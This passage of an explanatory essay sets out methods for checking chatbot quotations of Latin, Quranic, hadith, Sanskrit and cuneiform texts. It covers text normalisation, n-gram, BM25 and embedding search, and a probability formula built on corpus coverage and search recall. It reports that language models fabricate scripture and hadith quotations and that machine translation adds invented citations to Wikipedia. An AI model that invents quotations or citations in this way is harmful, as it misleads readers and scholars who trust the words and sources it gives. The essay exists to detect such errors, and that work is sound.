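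The program first normalises both texts by removing differences that don't affect the meaning. It ignores capitalisation and punctuation, and changes every *v* to *u* because Latin editors disagree about which letter to print. *Obstupui* and *obstipui* are two spellings of one word, so a list of known variants can match them. That leaves one real difference, the missing *-que*, which means "and".

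A second program, called a lemmatiser, reduces each word to its dictionary form. *Haesit* becomes *haereo*, "stick", and *faucibus* becomes *fauces*, "throat". The search can then find the original line even if the quotation changes a tense or a case. But a misquotation in the wrong tense would then look correct, so the program has to keep the original forms for the final comparison.

An exact search for the whole line fails because of the *-que*. A search for the last five words, *comae et uox faucibus haesit*, finds four matches, because Virgil repeats the entire line in the third book and ends a line in the fourth book and another in the twelfth with the same five words. A program that stopped at the first match could mark a correct passage reference as wrong. The program should instead list every match and compare each with the chatbot's reference. When there is no reference, a neighbouring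 line usually identifies the passage, so it helps to ask for a longer quotation.

Because nobody knows in advance which five words will match, the program cuts the quotation into overlapping runs of words, called n-grams, and looks up each one. The seven words make five runs of three, and three of those runs occur in Virgil's line. Donald Sturgeon's tool for classical Chinese, one of those Duan describes, looks for identical runs of four characters, then checks the text on either side to find where the match begins and ends. Other programs use the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare gene sequences. It finds the stretch where two texts match best, allowing for gaps and substitutions.

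Searching for runs of words doesn't help when the order changes. *Loci Similes* (Schelb, Wittweiler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a letter by Jerome, who translated much of the Latin Bible. Jerome wrote *haesit uox faucibus* of a young woman's shocked family. Virgil's line does not contain those three words in that order. If a chatbot credited Jerome's wording to Virgil, the program would have to ignore word order to find the matching line.

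The usual choice is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that many search engines still use. It scores a passage by adding up a contribution from each word that the passage shares with the quotation:

score = sum over shared words of IDF × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × L/A))

Here f is how often the word occurs in the passage, L is the length of the passage and A is the average length. The constants k and b limit the effect of repetition and of long passages. IDF measures how rare the word is. If n of the N passages in the corpus contain it,

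IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

In a corpus of 90,000 passages, a word found in ten of them has an IDF of about 9.1, and a word found in 30,000 has one of about 1.1. *Fauces* and *haereo* therefore count for much more than *et*, and Virgil's line should appear near the top of the results even when the search uses Jerome's rearranged version.

A paraphrase may share no words with its source, but embeddings can help find it. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that a language model assigns to a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program compares the quotation's embedding with that of every passage and returns the closest matches. This could lead from "my tongue would not move for fear" to Virgil's line, but it would also return dozens of other descriptions of fear in Latin poetry. An invented line in Virgil's manner has close matches too,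 so a high similarity score only identifies a passage to compare and is no evidence that the quoted words exist.

The comparison lines up the quotation and the best candidate word by word. A standard measure is the word error rate, the number of substituted, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the source. The chatbot's version of Virgil's line has one altered word in seven, a rate of 0.14, if the two spellings of *obstipui* count as the same. Someone has to decide how much difference to tolerate. The rate doesn't distinguish a harmless slip from a missing "not", so the auditor should see the differing words as well as the number.

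### Spelling and the wrong exact match

Normalising even a short, fixed and fully digitised text like the Quran can take a lot of work. Printed copies use an old spelling called Uthmani, while most Arabic software is designed for the modern standard one. In Uthmani spelling, a small sign above a letter often marks a long *a*. The modern spelling replaces this sign with a full letter in most words but leaves it out in others, including *al-rahman*, "the merciful", so no single rule for the sign is right for every word. Elnawasany (2026), in *A Corpus-Aligned Uthmani-to-Standard Quranic Word Mapping and a Deterministic Recitation Validator*, found that functions in two popular software toolkits delete the sign, which gives the correct modern form for only 359 of 2,290 words.

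Elnawasany lined up all 6,236 verses in both spellings and extracted a table of those 2,290 words. This table and some further rules made 90.9 percent of verses identical in the two spellings, but the other 567 still differed. An exact search for one of these in full would fail even if the chatbot had quoted it perfectly, so the later, less strict stages are necessary.

Sanskrit raises a similar problem at the boundaries between words. Under the rules called sandhi, neighbouring sounds merge or change, so *rāmaḥ* followed by *asti* becomes *rāmo 'sti*. Digital texts also differ in spacing and in how they write nasal sounds, and scholars use several systems for writing Sanskrit in Latin letters. A program has to convert everything to one system, then either undo the sandhi or ignore spaces and search for runs of letters. Searching for runs of letters is cruder but less likely to fail, because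 software that splits Sanskrit words sometimes splits them in the wrong place.

Hebrew scribes vary in how many vowel letters they write. In 2018 Avi Shmidman, Moshe Koppel and Ely Porat allowed for this by representing each word by its two rarest letters, which are seldom the optional vowel letters. They then looked for runs of four or five words that differed in at most one word. Their program found more than 4,600 pairs of parallel passages in the Babylonian Talmud in about half a minute.

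Both approximate and exact searches can find the wrong passage. Elnawasany also built a program that identifies recited verses in four stages: exact words, related word forms, a match of at least 60 percent of the words, and approximate spelling. It passed 122 of 124 tests. Both failures involved chapter 112, which opens *qul huwa llahu ahad*, "Say: He is God, the One". The test replaced *ahad* with *wahid*, another word for "one". All four words of the altered line occur in a longer verse, 6:19, and the program accepted that verse as an exact match. When the same substitution was made in the whole fifteen-word chapter, the program identified the input as the chapter's last verse with ten words added.

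This is a serious weakness for checking chatbots, since replacing a word with a synonym is the sort of change a language model makes. Elnawasany traces it to a search that accepts the first passage containing all the words, without checking how much of the passage they cover or whether another passage nearly matches. A better program would score all the candidates together and reward words in the right order. A very short quotation from the Quran may also match more than one verse. By Elnawasany's count, 16.5 percent of its verses share their first four words with at least one other verse, and 88 verses begin "O you who believe".

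Long quotations are harder to search for because they often span more than one of the units that a corpus is divided into. Elnawasany's program switches to aligning several verses when the input exceeds eight words. Raising that limit to 20 words cut its accuracy from 98.4 to 88.7 percent. Many of the quotations to be checked are longer than one verse or sentence, so a search should use overlapping stretches of text as well as the corpus's own divisions.

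A stage of a search program can also stop running without anyone noticing. *Muslim* (2026), an account of the voice assistant that uses this program, reports that an earlier accuracy figure of 99.2 percent came from a computer that lacked an optional piece of software, so the approximate-spelling stage had not run. The score was higher without that stage because it gave a wrong answer in one of the tests. Anyone who runs such checks in bulk should test the program every day with known quotations, some containing deliberate errors, to confirm that all the stages still work.

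### Why word matching beats meaning in Latin

Schelb and colleagues built *Loci Similes* to compare methods of finding borrowed Latin. It contains about 176,000 segments, mostly single sentences. About 85,000 come from three authors who borrowed from others: the Christian writers Jerome and Lactantius and the epic poet Valerius Flaccus. The other 91,000 come from eleven classical authors, including Cicero, Virgil and Ovid. Experts verified 1,490 places where the first group echoes the second, all but one of which already appeared in published scholarship.

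They labelled each echo as a verbatim reference or an allusion. "Verbatim" is generous here, since two dictionary forms in common, close together, are enough. The test gave each method a borrowing sentence and ranked all the classical segments by how well they matched it. These are the average shares of the correct sources that appeared near the top:

| Method | Verbatim, top 10 | Verbatim, top 100 | Allusions, top 10 |
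|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, words as written | 67.7% | 75.6% | 12.2% |
| BM25, dictionary forms | 64.0% | 77.6% | 12.0% |
| LatinBERT, comparing word by word | 56.7% | 68.8% | 10.0% |
| BGE-M3, one embedding per sentence | 50.1% | 63.5% | 7.5% |
| SPhilBERTa, one embedding per sentence | 40.9% | 56.3% | 6.2% |

BM25, which needs no training, was better at finding verbatim references in the top ten than both BGE-M3 and SPhilBERTa. BGE-M3, which Schelb and colleagues had trained further on examples of Latin borrowing, did best among the sentence-embedding models. SPhilBERTa was built for Latin, Ancient Greek and English.

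Part of their explanation is that Latin words have many endings. Language models cut words into pieces, and different forms of one verb may share few pieces, whereas a lemmatiser reduces them to the same dictionary form. This can't be the main reason, because BM25 did best in the top ten without a lemmatiser. A more convincing explanation is that an embedding compresses a whole sentence into one list of numbers. Jerome begins one passage with *nosce te*, "know yourself", and goes on to discuss plain style. The two borrowed words hardly affect the embedding, which mostly reflects the discussion of style. LatinBERT's better result fits this explanation, since that method compares individual words.

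The benchmark also somewhat favours word matching. Schelb and colleagues originally found 275 of the references with an n-gram search, and even the allusions share an average of 1.65 dictionary forms with their sources. Embeddings might outperform word matching on a collection of pure paraphrases.

Most of the borrowings are much harder to find than an exact quotation, so the results are more encouraging for checking chatbot quotations than the 67.7 percent figure alone. The verbatim references share an average of 5.1 dictionary forms with their sources, and those in Valerius Flaccus only about two. A correct quotation of 25 words shares all 25, in the same order. Schelb and colleagues also tested programs that decide whether two given passages are related, and these did better when the passages shared more words. Their F1 score, which is 1 at best, combines the share of true references a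 program finds with the share of its finds that are true. The programs scored around 0.5 on Valerius's verbatim references. They scored 0.99 on Lactantius's borrowings from Lucretius, which share 13 dictionary forms on average, but there were only 24 of these.

The benchmark includes no plain quotations of 25 words, so this is an extrapolation, though a fairly safe one. If the passage is in the corpus and the spelling rules work, a genuine quotation of ten words or more should nearly always rank first. Even a quotation with five of its 25 words replaced would have 20 left to match.

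Common words can still lead a program to the wrong source. Jerome writes *omnia timeo*, "I fear everything", and credits the thought to "the pagan poet". He means Virgil, whose phrase is *omnia tuta timens*, "fearing everything, even what is safe". The program matched Jerome's words to a passage of Cicero that contained the ordinary words but not the distinctive *tuta*, although the word "poet" would have alerted a human reader.

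A second program can filter what a search returns. Schelb and colleagues paired each sentence with its top 100 candidates and ran every pair through a trained classifier, which cut the number of passages to inspect from 28,240 to 1,901. Those 1,901 contained 185 of the 294 true references. This saves a lot of work for a philologist looking for unknown borrowings, but about nine in ten of the remaining passages are false matches. For plain quotations, a word-by-word comparison can do the filtering with less computation, and anyone can see why it gave its result.

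Embeddings are most useful when the chatbot supplies only a translation, because an English sentence shares no words with its Sanskrit original. *When Do Agents Help?* (2026) tested several ways of matching Pali, Sanskrit, Tibetan and Hebrew texts with their translations. MITRA-E, an embedding model, reached 84 percent of the highest score possible for such a method in Sanskrit and 90 percent in Tibetan. In Pali verse, the highest possible score was low (10.8 percent for the *Therīgāthā*, the verses of the early Buddhist nuns), because one English sentence often covers more than three lines of the original. A large language model given the task directly recovered 93.4 percent of the correct pairings across the four languages, and one working in several steps as an agent recovered 93.9 percent.

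These programs were given the text each translation belonged to. Finding one translated sentence in a whole literature is much harder, and several real passages may fit a loose translation equally well.

### How models quote the Quran and hadith

The fullest test of these methods on chatbot quotations is a competition that Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) describe in *IslamicEval 2025*. They put 251 questions about Islam to six language models and told each model to cite the Quran and hadith in its answers. This produced 1,506 answers, minus a few questions that one model left unanswered. Experts in Islamic studies marked every intended quotation as correct or incorrect. They checked hadiths against the six most authoritative Sunni collections and supplied the correct wording where they could find it.

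| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 1,104 | 84.1% | 654 | 59.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned for Arabic, with search | 1,634 | 82.0% | 467 | 63.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned for Arabic | 548 | 65.3% | 372 | 38.2% |
| Jais 13B | 151 | 41.7% | 83 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 379 | 6.9% | 55 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 4.8% | 564 | 0.5% |

The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. All six models are small by current standards. Llama quoted 564 hadiths, of which about three were correct. It had plainly learned to include hadiths in answers to religious questions, but not the hadiths themselves. Giving Gemma a search tool raised its accuracy on hadiths from 38.2 to 63.2 percent, so more than a third were still wrong.

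The competitors then had to build programs for three tasks, each tested on 104 answers. The first was to locate the quotations within an answer. Al Adel, Soliman and colleagues (2025), in *BurhanAI at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task*, had the best result, an F1 of 90.1 out of 100, using a language model that could also write and run code. A program that relied on fixed rules and patterns scored only 67.0, because models introduce quotations in too many ways for the rules to cover. Any bulk check needs this step, since a search can only test a quotation once its start and end are marked.

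The second task was to judge whether each quotation was correct. Since 70 percent were correct, approving everything would score 70 percent. The best program, described in *TCE at IslamicEval 2025* (ElKoumy, Allam and colleagues, 2025), scored 89.8 percent. To find the nearest verses, it checked how many of the quoted words each verse contained and how closely they followed the quoted order. To find hadiths, it compared runs of up to seven characters, giving rare ones more weight. A language model then compared the quotation with each candidate in turn and stopped at the first match.

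The program's most common mistake was the more dangerous one, approving false quotations. In a preliminary test, the version that used OpenAI's GPT-4o approved 98.6 percent of the genuine quotations, but about 13 percent of everything it approved was false. Those figures imply that it approved more than a fifth of the false quotations. ElKoumy and colleagues attribute this to false quotations that closely resemble the real text. When a small open model did the comparison, the program approved most of the false quotations. The search stage had found the right passages, so a strict comparison by ordinary software would have caught many of these errors.

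Strict matching can reject genuine hadiths, however, because reports of the same saying differ in wording. Another team required an exact match for hadiths and judged only 76.7 percent of them correctly, while ElKoumy and colleagues allowed small variations and got 86.6 percent right. Both teams did better on the Quran, a shorter text with one standard wording. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), which describes an Islamic question-answering system with separate handling for scripture, still lists better checking of hadith quotations as future work. The competition required every program to give a verdict on every quotation, but Rushdi, Khan and Akengin later added the option of abstaining in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*.

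The third task was to correct the false quotations. It was hard because the programs had to reproduce the original exactly, down to most of the vowel marks. The best program got 68.2 percent right and the only other full entry got 66.6 percent. A program that declared every error uncorrectable would have scored 67.5 percent, because for about two thirds of the false quotations the experts could find no real verse or hadith that the model had garbled. Most of the errors in this test were inventions, and a program that replaced each of them with the nearest real text would have hidden the problem.

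The results need some caution because only one expert marked each answer at first, although the organisers reviewed the test answers several times. Verse numbers and chains of narrators did not count, so a real hadith credited to the wrong collection passed as correct. The 2026 edition fills this gap. IslamicEval 2026's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* explains that the new edition splits each citation into verse, hadith text, chain of narrators and claimed source. Magdy's *Call for Participation* (2026) limits the competing programs to models of up to 13 billion parameters, so this edition will not show how well the largest models can check quotations.

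Larger models recognise these texts more reliably. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) used multiple-choice questions, and GPT-5 identified the right verse 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for GPT-4o and 26.6 percent for GPT-3.5. GPT-5 also named the right source for 87.6 percent of hadiths. But recognising a verse among several options is much easier than writing it out from memory, so these figures can't replace IslamicEval's. Bible quotations give a rough indication of how well current models quote from memory. In Australian Prayer Network's *AI's Bible Misquotes Range From 15% to 60%* (2026), Bobby Gruenewald of the Bible app YouVersion says that even the best model misquotes the most popular translations at least 15 percent of the time. Some of those errors are commas or small changes of wording, which a normalised search would ignore or report as minor.

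### What each field can search

For Latin and Greek, the free Tesserae website finds passages that share words within its own collection. Two programs, passim and TextPAIR, work on any texts a user supplies. Passim began with nineteenth-century American newspapers, and historians have since used it on Arabic books. Elsewhere, the choice of tools depends heavily on the field:

| Field | Main collections | Tools for reworked passages | Chief obstacle |
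|---|---|---|---|
| Sanskrit | GRETIL, Digital Corpus of Sanskrit | DharmaMitra, mostly for Buddhist texts | Merged words, several transliterations |
| Tibetan | Buddhist Digital Resource Center | DharmaMitra | No spaces between words, errors in scanned texts |
| Classical Chinese | Chinese Text Project, CBETA | Chinese Text Project, Evol | Variant characters |
| Hebrew and Aramaic | Sefaria, Responsa Project | Dicta | Optional vowel letters, abbreviations |
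| Syriac | Digital Syriac Corpus, Simtho | Mainly general programs such as passim | Optional vowel signs, few lemmatised texts |
| Coptic | Coptic Scriptorium | Mainly general programs such as passim | Dialects, differing word division |
| Cuneiform | Oracc, Electronic Babylonian Library | Electronic Babylonian Library, for matching fragments | Signs with several readings, broken tablets |

Of these fields, classical Chinese has the best search tools. On the Chinese Text Project's website, a user can paste in a passage, set how close a match must be, and get back similar passages from other works. The Evol project displays the 14 million pairs mentioned earlier and has published its code so others can run the same search on their own texts. N-grams also suit Chinese because each character is a meaningful unit, so a program doesn't need to find word boundaries. The same approach works for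 Tibetan, where a dot separates the syllables.

Hebrew scholars can paste a text into a tool from Dicta, an Israeli research centre, and see which phrases come from the Bible or the Talmud. DharmaMitra, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, searches Buddhist literature across Sanskrit, Pali, Tibetan and Chinese by meaning as well as wording. That can help with a quotation whose Sanskrit original is lost but whose Tibetan translation survives. DharmaMitra is less useful for a law book or a court poem. To check those, an auditor would have to download the texts from GRETIL, a free collection based in Göttingen, and set up a search.

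Syriac and Coptic scholars can search for words on public websites, but they have few ready-made tools for finding altered passages. This matters less than it may seem. Duan recommends simple word and character matching for languages with few digital resources, because they have too little text to train anything more elaborate. A competent programmer could build an n-gram search for the whole Digital Syriac Corpus in a few days. Writing the spelling rules would take longer and require a Syriacist's advice, but it would only need to be done once.

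Cuneiform needs the most preparation. One sign can stand for several syllables or a whole word, and two editors may transcribe the same line differently. The Electronic Babylonian Library in Munich therefore lets users search by sign, whatever reading an editor chose. Its researchers also use sequence matching to identify which fragments belong to the same composition. A ten-word quotation may include words that are missing from every surviving tablet and that an editor has restored. The search should report the square brackets that mark such restorations rather than strip them out with the punctuation.

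Running these searches in bulk also depends on permission. Sefaria, GRETIL and CBETA (the main collection of Chinese Buddhist texts) let anyone download their texts. The *Thesaurus Linguae Graecae*, which contains nearly all of ancient Greek literature, requires a subscription and forbids bulk downloading. An auditor with a thousand Greek quotations would therefore need an agreement with its owners or a smaller open collection.

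Many printed books are in no digitised collection. If the auditor can get a copy, scanning it and running text-recognition software takes a few hours. The result will contain misread letters, but Duan notes that these disrupt matching by characters less than matching by words. A library that owns the 2019 printing of Setsuko's diary could check ChatGPT's lines this way without a reader of Japanese, if it had the lines in Japanese rather than in ChatGPT's English.

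## What finding or not finding the words proves

When a search finds nothing, either the model fabricated the quotation or the search missed genuine words. The corpus may lack the text, which is more likely when coverage (the share of the field's surviving texts that the corpus contains) is low. The program may also overlook a passage that is in the corpus, which is more likely when recall (the share of such passages that it finds) is low. An auditor can use coverage, recall and an estimate of how often the model fabricates quotations to calculate the probability that an unfound quotation is fabricated.

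Suppose a chatbot has supplied 1,000 quotations and 200 of them are fabricated. That is close to the share of Quran verses that the two best models in IslamicEval got wrong. Call this share f, coverage c and recall r. The search finds a genuine quotation only if the corpus contains it and the program then spots it, so it finds a share cr of the genuine quotations and misses 1 − cr. Assume for now that a fabricated quotation never matches anything. The unfound pile then contains every fabrication plus the genuine quotations that the search missed, and the probability that a quotation in it is fabricated is

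f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − cr))

With coverage of 0.99 and recall of 0.95, cr is 0.9405. The search misses about 6 percent of the 800 genuine quotations, or 48. The unfound pile holds 248 quotations, and 200 of those, or 81 percent, are fabricated. Changing either number alters the result a great deal:

| Corpus and search | Coverage | Recall | Genuine quotations missed | Fabricated share of the unfound |
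|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete corpus, good search | 0.99 | 0.95 | 48 of 800 | 81% |
| Thin corpus, good search | 0.30 | 0.95 | 572 of 800 | 26% |
| Nearly complete corpus, weak search | 0.99 | 0.68 | 261 of 800 | 43% |

If nearly every line of a canon is online, a failed search nearly settles whether a quotation is genuine. In a field whose texts are mostly in manuscript, a failed search only raises the probability that the quotation is not genuine from 20 to 26 percent, and even software that never overlooked a match would leave it at 26 percent. In the nearly complete corpus, better software can raise that probability from 43 to 81 percent, but an auditor who deleted every quotation the search failed to find would still lose 48 genuine ones.

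The result also depends on f. If a careful scholar gets only 2 percent of quotations wrong, one the search doesn't find has a 26 percent chance of being false, even with the good search and the nearly complete corpus. An auditor who doesn't know f can estimate it from the whole batch. If the search finds a share s of all the quotations, then s = (1 − f)cr, so f = 1 − s/cr. This works well when coverage is high, but not in a thin corpus. If the search finds 22.8 percent of a batch, the estimate of f is 20 percent with coverage of 0.30, but 4 percent with coverage of 0.25 and 31 percent with 0.35. Few fields have coverage estimates that precise.

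### How much of each field a search can reach

A verdict of "not found" is provisional when the corpus is still growing, so it should carry a date. Nobody expects to add a verse to the Quran, but archaeologists keep finding cuneiform tablets and scholars keep publishing those already in museums. PaleoJudaica's *The missing cuneiform evidence* (2026) quotes the Assyriologist Cécile Michel, who calls any reconstruction from excavated archives provisional.

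| Field | Best available figures | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| Quran | All 6,236 verses online | Verses of the standard text |
| Classical Latin | Nearly all literature from before AD 200 online | Literary works, not inscriptions |
| Indian manuscripts | Over 5 million catalogued, of 7 to 30 million | Manuscripts in all languages, most without searchable text |
| Cuneiform | About 350,000 catalogued, of 550,000 | Inscribed objects, including fragments |

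Even the Quran has small variations. In its first chapter, most printed copies call God the "master" of the day of judgement, while a reading common in North and West Africa has "king". If a corpus contained only the more common reading, an accurate quotation of the other would appear to have one word wrong.

For Latin, the Packard Humanities Institute's free website holds nearly every literary text written before AD 200, so 0.99 is a reasonable guess for its coverage, though not a measurement. That figure applies only to this corpus. Schelb and colleagues' benchmark, for example, leaves out Livy, Seneca and Tacitus, so a search of it would miss every genuine sentence those three wrote.

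Coverage figures can be wrong, as those for Latin inscriptions show. In *The Archaeological Distribution of the Cuneiform Corpus*, Rattenborg, Smidt and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate of close to 500,000 surviving Latin inscriptions and a study that drew more than 600,000 from two databases. Dividing the second number by the first gives a coverage of about 120 percent, presumably because the databases list many of the same inscriptions.

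The cuneiform total in the table is Michael Streck's 2010 estimate, which Rattenborg and colleagues review. The catalogue of the Cuneiform Digital Library Initiative covers 64 percent of it, but a catalogue entry describes a tablet and may not include its text. *SumTablets* (Simmons 2026) pairs 91,606 Sumerian tablets with published transliterations. That is 17 percent of Streck's total, and it excludes Akkadian, Hittite and the other languages written in cuneiform. The searchable share of all cuneiform texts probably lies between 17 and 64 percent. With f at 0.2 and recall at 0.95, the probability that an unfound quotation is fabricated would then be between 23 and 39 percent.

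Counting objects gives a broken receipt the same weight as a complete tablet of *Gilgamesh*, and it counts pieces of one tablet separately. At Ebla in Syria, archaeologists recorded about 11,000 pieces, while the site's digital archive contains just over 3,000 edited tablets. Dividing the second figure by the first gives coverage of under 30 percent, which is too low because many of the pieces are fragments that will join to make fewer tablets.

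The Indian totals are even less certain. Wujastyk's *Indian Manuscripts* (2011) gives 7 million as the working figure of India's National Mission for Manuscripts, and 30 million as an estimate by David Pingree, a historian of science who included private collections. A Brahman family in the countryside may keep two or three thousand manuscripts in a cupboard. The Mission had nearly 2 million records in 2011. A later summary of its data by the Twitter user bhAratendu lists more than 5 million, of which 2,389,016 are Sanskrit. The catalogued share is therefore anywhere from 17 to 71 percent, depending on which total is used.

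Catalogue entries usually give only a title, an author and a length, so they can't be used to find a 25-word quotation. GRETIL has searchable text for hundreds of Sanskrit works. Since many manuscripts are copies of the same work, it must cover a larger share of works than a count of manuscripts would suggest. But a corpus can include a work without including every version of it. Wujastyk notes that Kālidāsa's play *Śakuntalā* survives in several versions, and that the Bengali manuscripts have extra verses and prose that emphasise its erotic content. A search of another version would miss a genuine quotation from those passages.

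Coverage is better for checking quotations than these totals suggest, because nobody can quote a text that nobody has read. *Automated sign detection across the Electronic Babylonian Library* (Che, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the half million or more surviving tablets remain unread or only partly studied. For Greek, *AI Model for Ancient Papyri* (languagehat, 2026) quotes the papyrologist Anna Dolganov's figure of one million papyri that no one has ever read.

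If a diary has never been online, the corpus will lack it, but a model answering from memory can't quote it accurately either. The difficult cases are texts that the corpus lacks but the model may have learned, such as Sanskrit works in scanned books or manuscript passages that a scholar printed in an article. No catalogue lists these texts, so the field-wide figures are only a rough guide to c in the formula.

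Machine transcription may eventually make unread tablets searchable. *TabletVLM* (Cheng, Lu and Anderson, 2026) describes a model that transcribes photographs of tablets. On 4,805 tablet sides it had not seen, its error rate was 30 percent of signs, compared with 77 percent for an earlier system retrained on the same material. If the errors fell at random, a quotation of 20 signs would keep about six of its 18 three-sign runs intact, enough for an n-gram search to find the tablet. In practice, the errors probably cluster where the clay is damaged. The model also did worse on rare signs, which are the most useful for a search. Such a transcription could point an expert to a tablet but couldn't confirm the wording, since even a perfectly accurate quotation would differ from it at about six signs in 20. The test also used only administrative records from around 2100 to 2000 BC, which people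 seldom quote.

### Measuring recall with genuine quotations

To estimate recall, an auditor can search for quotations already known to be genuine and count how many the program finds. The quotations should come from printed editions or scholarly articles, because lines copied from the corpus would match too easily. They should be 10 to 50 words long, and some should contain the errors that chatbots make, such as a missing word or a synonym in place of the original word. The auditor has to confirm by hand that the corpus contains each passage.

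If the program finds 190 of 200 such quotations, its measured recall is 95 percent, but the true figure could easily be anywhere from 91 to 97 percent. If coverage is 99 percent, the probability that an unfound quotation is fabricated would be between 72 and 86 percent. A larger sample would narrow the range.

High average recall can hide a group of passages that the program never finds. If it misses every verse with a certain old spelling, a failed search for one of those verses is worthless as evidence. An auditor should therefore test recall separately for prose, verse and each spelling system in use.

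The formula uses coverage and recall only as a product, cr, so an auditor can also measure that product directly. The auditor takes 200 quotations from the footnotes of recent articles in the field, searches for them without first checking whether the corpus contains them, and uses the share found as cr. This avoids having to guess how many manuscripts in India are missing from the corpus. But the sample should resemble what people ask chatbots about, and scholars' footnotes probably cite more obscure texts. That would make cr too low and the auditor too lenient towards quotations that the search doesn't find.

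The worked cases use a recall of 68 percent, which Schelb and colleagues measured in the top ten matches for verbatim Latin borrowings. These are harder to find than plain quotations. In the top thousand matches, recall rose to 87 percent, which would raise the probability that a quotation the search missed is fabricated from 43 to 64 percent. A thousand passages are too many for a person to read for every quotation, but a program can compare them all word by word.

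### When a match is misleading

The formula assumes that a fabricated quotation never matches anything. But in IslamicEval, the program that used GPT-4o to compare texts approved more than a fifth of the false quotations. If a fifth of the 200 fabrications match something, 160 remain among the quotations not found. With the good search and the nearly complete corpus, the fabricated share of those quotations falls only from 81 to 77 percent.

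False matches have a larger effect among the quotations that the search finds. In the nearly complete corpus, the search finds 752 genuine quotations and 40 fabrications, so 5 percent of the matches are false. In the thin corpus, it finds the same 40 fabrications but only 228 genuine quotations, so 15 percent are false. Since 20 percent of the whole batch was fabricated, a match in the thin corpus provides little reassurance. Even a strict word-for-word comparison can't detect a problem with the matching text itself.

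Some matches are coincidences. Schelb and colleagues had to discard many that rested on stock phrases such as *puncto temporis*, "in a moment". To decide whether a shared phrase was a real borrowing, their experts considered how rare the words were, whether the phrase occurred elsewhere in a large Latin database, and whether the older passage added to the meaning of the newer one. An exact match of ten or more words is much less likely to be a coincidence, unless the words are a formula that many texts repeat.

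Even a long quotation that matches the source exactly may not express the author's own view. Sanskrit philosophical works regularly begin a discussion with the *pūrvapakṣa*, the opponent's position, which the author then refutes. A chatbot can quote that position word for word and present it as the author's belief. A search would confirm both the words and the reference, and only someone who read on to the reply would see the mistake. A program can at least show the surrounding paragraph, and in some works it can look for the short phrases that introduce an objection.

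The match may also be in a spurious work. The *Historia Augusta* includes invented letters from emperors, so a search for one of them in a Latin corpus that contains the work will find words the emperor never wrote. The auditor needs to know what scholars think of the work as well as whether the words are in it.

### Machine-written text in reference works

False matches are especially likely on the open web, because people publish what chatbots write. If somebody pastes a fabricated Sanskrit verse into a blog, a search engine may soon find it, and the next auditor may mistake the blog for independent evidence. Wikipedias in small languages show how much machine-written text can build up when few people can correct it.

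A search of Greenlandic Wikipedia could have matched a sentence that no Greenlander ever wrote. Greenlandic has about 60,000 speakers, but only one or two of them had contributed to the site in twenty years. Most of its articles were short or unintelligible. Machine translation had often produced nonsense, which the only active administrator, an academic expert in the language, had to find and delete. Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025) records that Wikimedia's Language Committee agreed in September 2025 to close the site, partly because of the risk of harm to the language.

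*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) includes an audit of 889 articles in many languages. It flagged 44 of the 106 Swahili articles (41.5 percent) as written by bots or Wikipedia's translation tool, compared with 7 percent or less in most European languages. The audit identified bots only by their user names, and a flagged article isn't necessarily bad, since a person may have corrected the translation. But a reader who finds a quotation in a flagged Swahili article can't tell whether the wording comes from a Swahili source or from a machine translation of an English one.

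Larger Wikipedias have more people to catch these problems, but some still get through. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that pays people to translate articles using language models. One draft cited a specific page of a book on the origins of the French noble La Bourdonnaye family. Ilyas Lebleu, a Wikipedia editor, looked up the page and found no mention of the family. Other articles had swapped sources, and a translation about the French Senate election of 1879 contained paragraphs based on unrelated material.

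A program cannot easily reject such references because the book exists and the page number is plausible. Wikipedia's editors now block any of the association's translators who receive four warnings within six months and then make another such error. The association has added a check by another language model, but says this does not replace human review. In March 2026 the English Wikipedia banned articles written by language models, but it still allows machine translation from other editions, so an error in one language can spread to another.

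A language model can also write the whole reference work. One drafts and maintains the entries in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that the site stopped reviewing edits without announcing the change. If a chatbot's quotation also appears in Grokipedia, two models have produced the same words, and one may have learned them from the other. None of these cases involves Sanskrit or Syriac, where even fewer readers could catch a false quotation.

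### What makes a corpus trustworthy

A trustworthy corpus identifies the printed edition or manuscript behind each text so that an auditor can consult it. It includes a full list of its contents, which is needed to estimate coverage, and labels works of doubtful authorship. It also records who changed a text and when.

The corpus should separate surviving words from those an editor has restored. This is becoming more important because AI can now supply the restorations. The Austrian Academy of Sciences is developing Apollo, a language model for Ancient Greek that will fill gaps in damaged papyri and inscriptions. In a comment on the languagehat post about it, Stephen Goranson hoped that publications would clearly distinguish legible words from conjecture. Restoration models and chatbots both produce words that are likely in context, so without clear labels, a fabricated quotation could match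 a line that a restoration model filled in and no ancient scribe wrote.

Dates provide a simple check for text copied from chatbots. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a line that appears in a corpus copy saved before then can't have come from it. An older copy can still contain human inventions, such as Zhemao's, or the output of early translation software, but its date rules out the most common source of new contamination. If every match for a quotation dates from after 2022 and none cites an edition, the auditor should record the quotation as not found.

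## Looking for anachronism, wrong grammar and broken metre

When a search finds nothing and the corpus is thin, an auditor can still check the quotation for something the supposed author could not have written. Philologists exposed some famous forgeries this way, but they usually had a whole document to read, and many of their proofs rest on a detail that appears once in several pages. A 25-word quotation from a chatbot may contain no such detail. The auditor also needs the words in the original language, because any oddity in a translation may come from the translator.

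### Satraps at the court of Constantine

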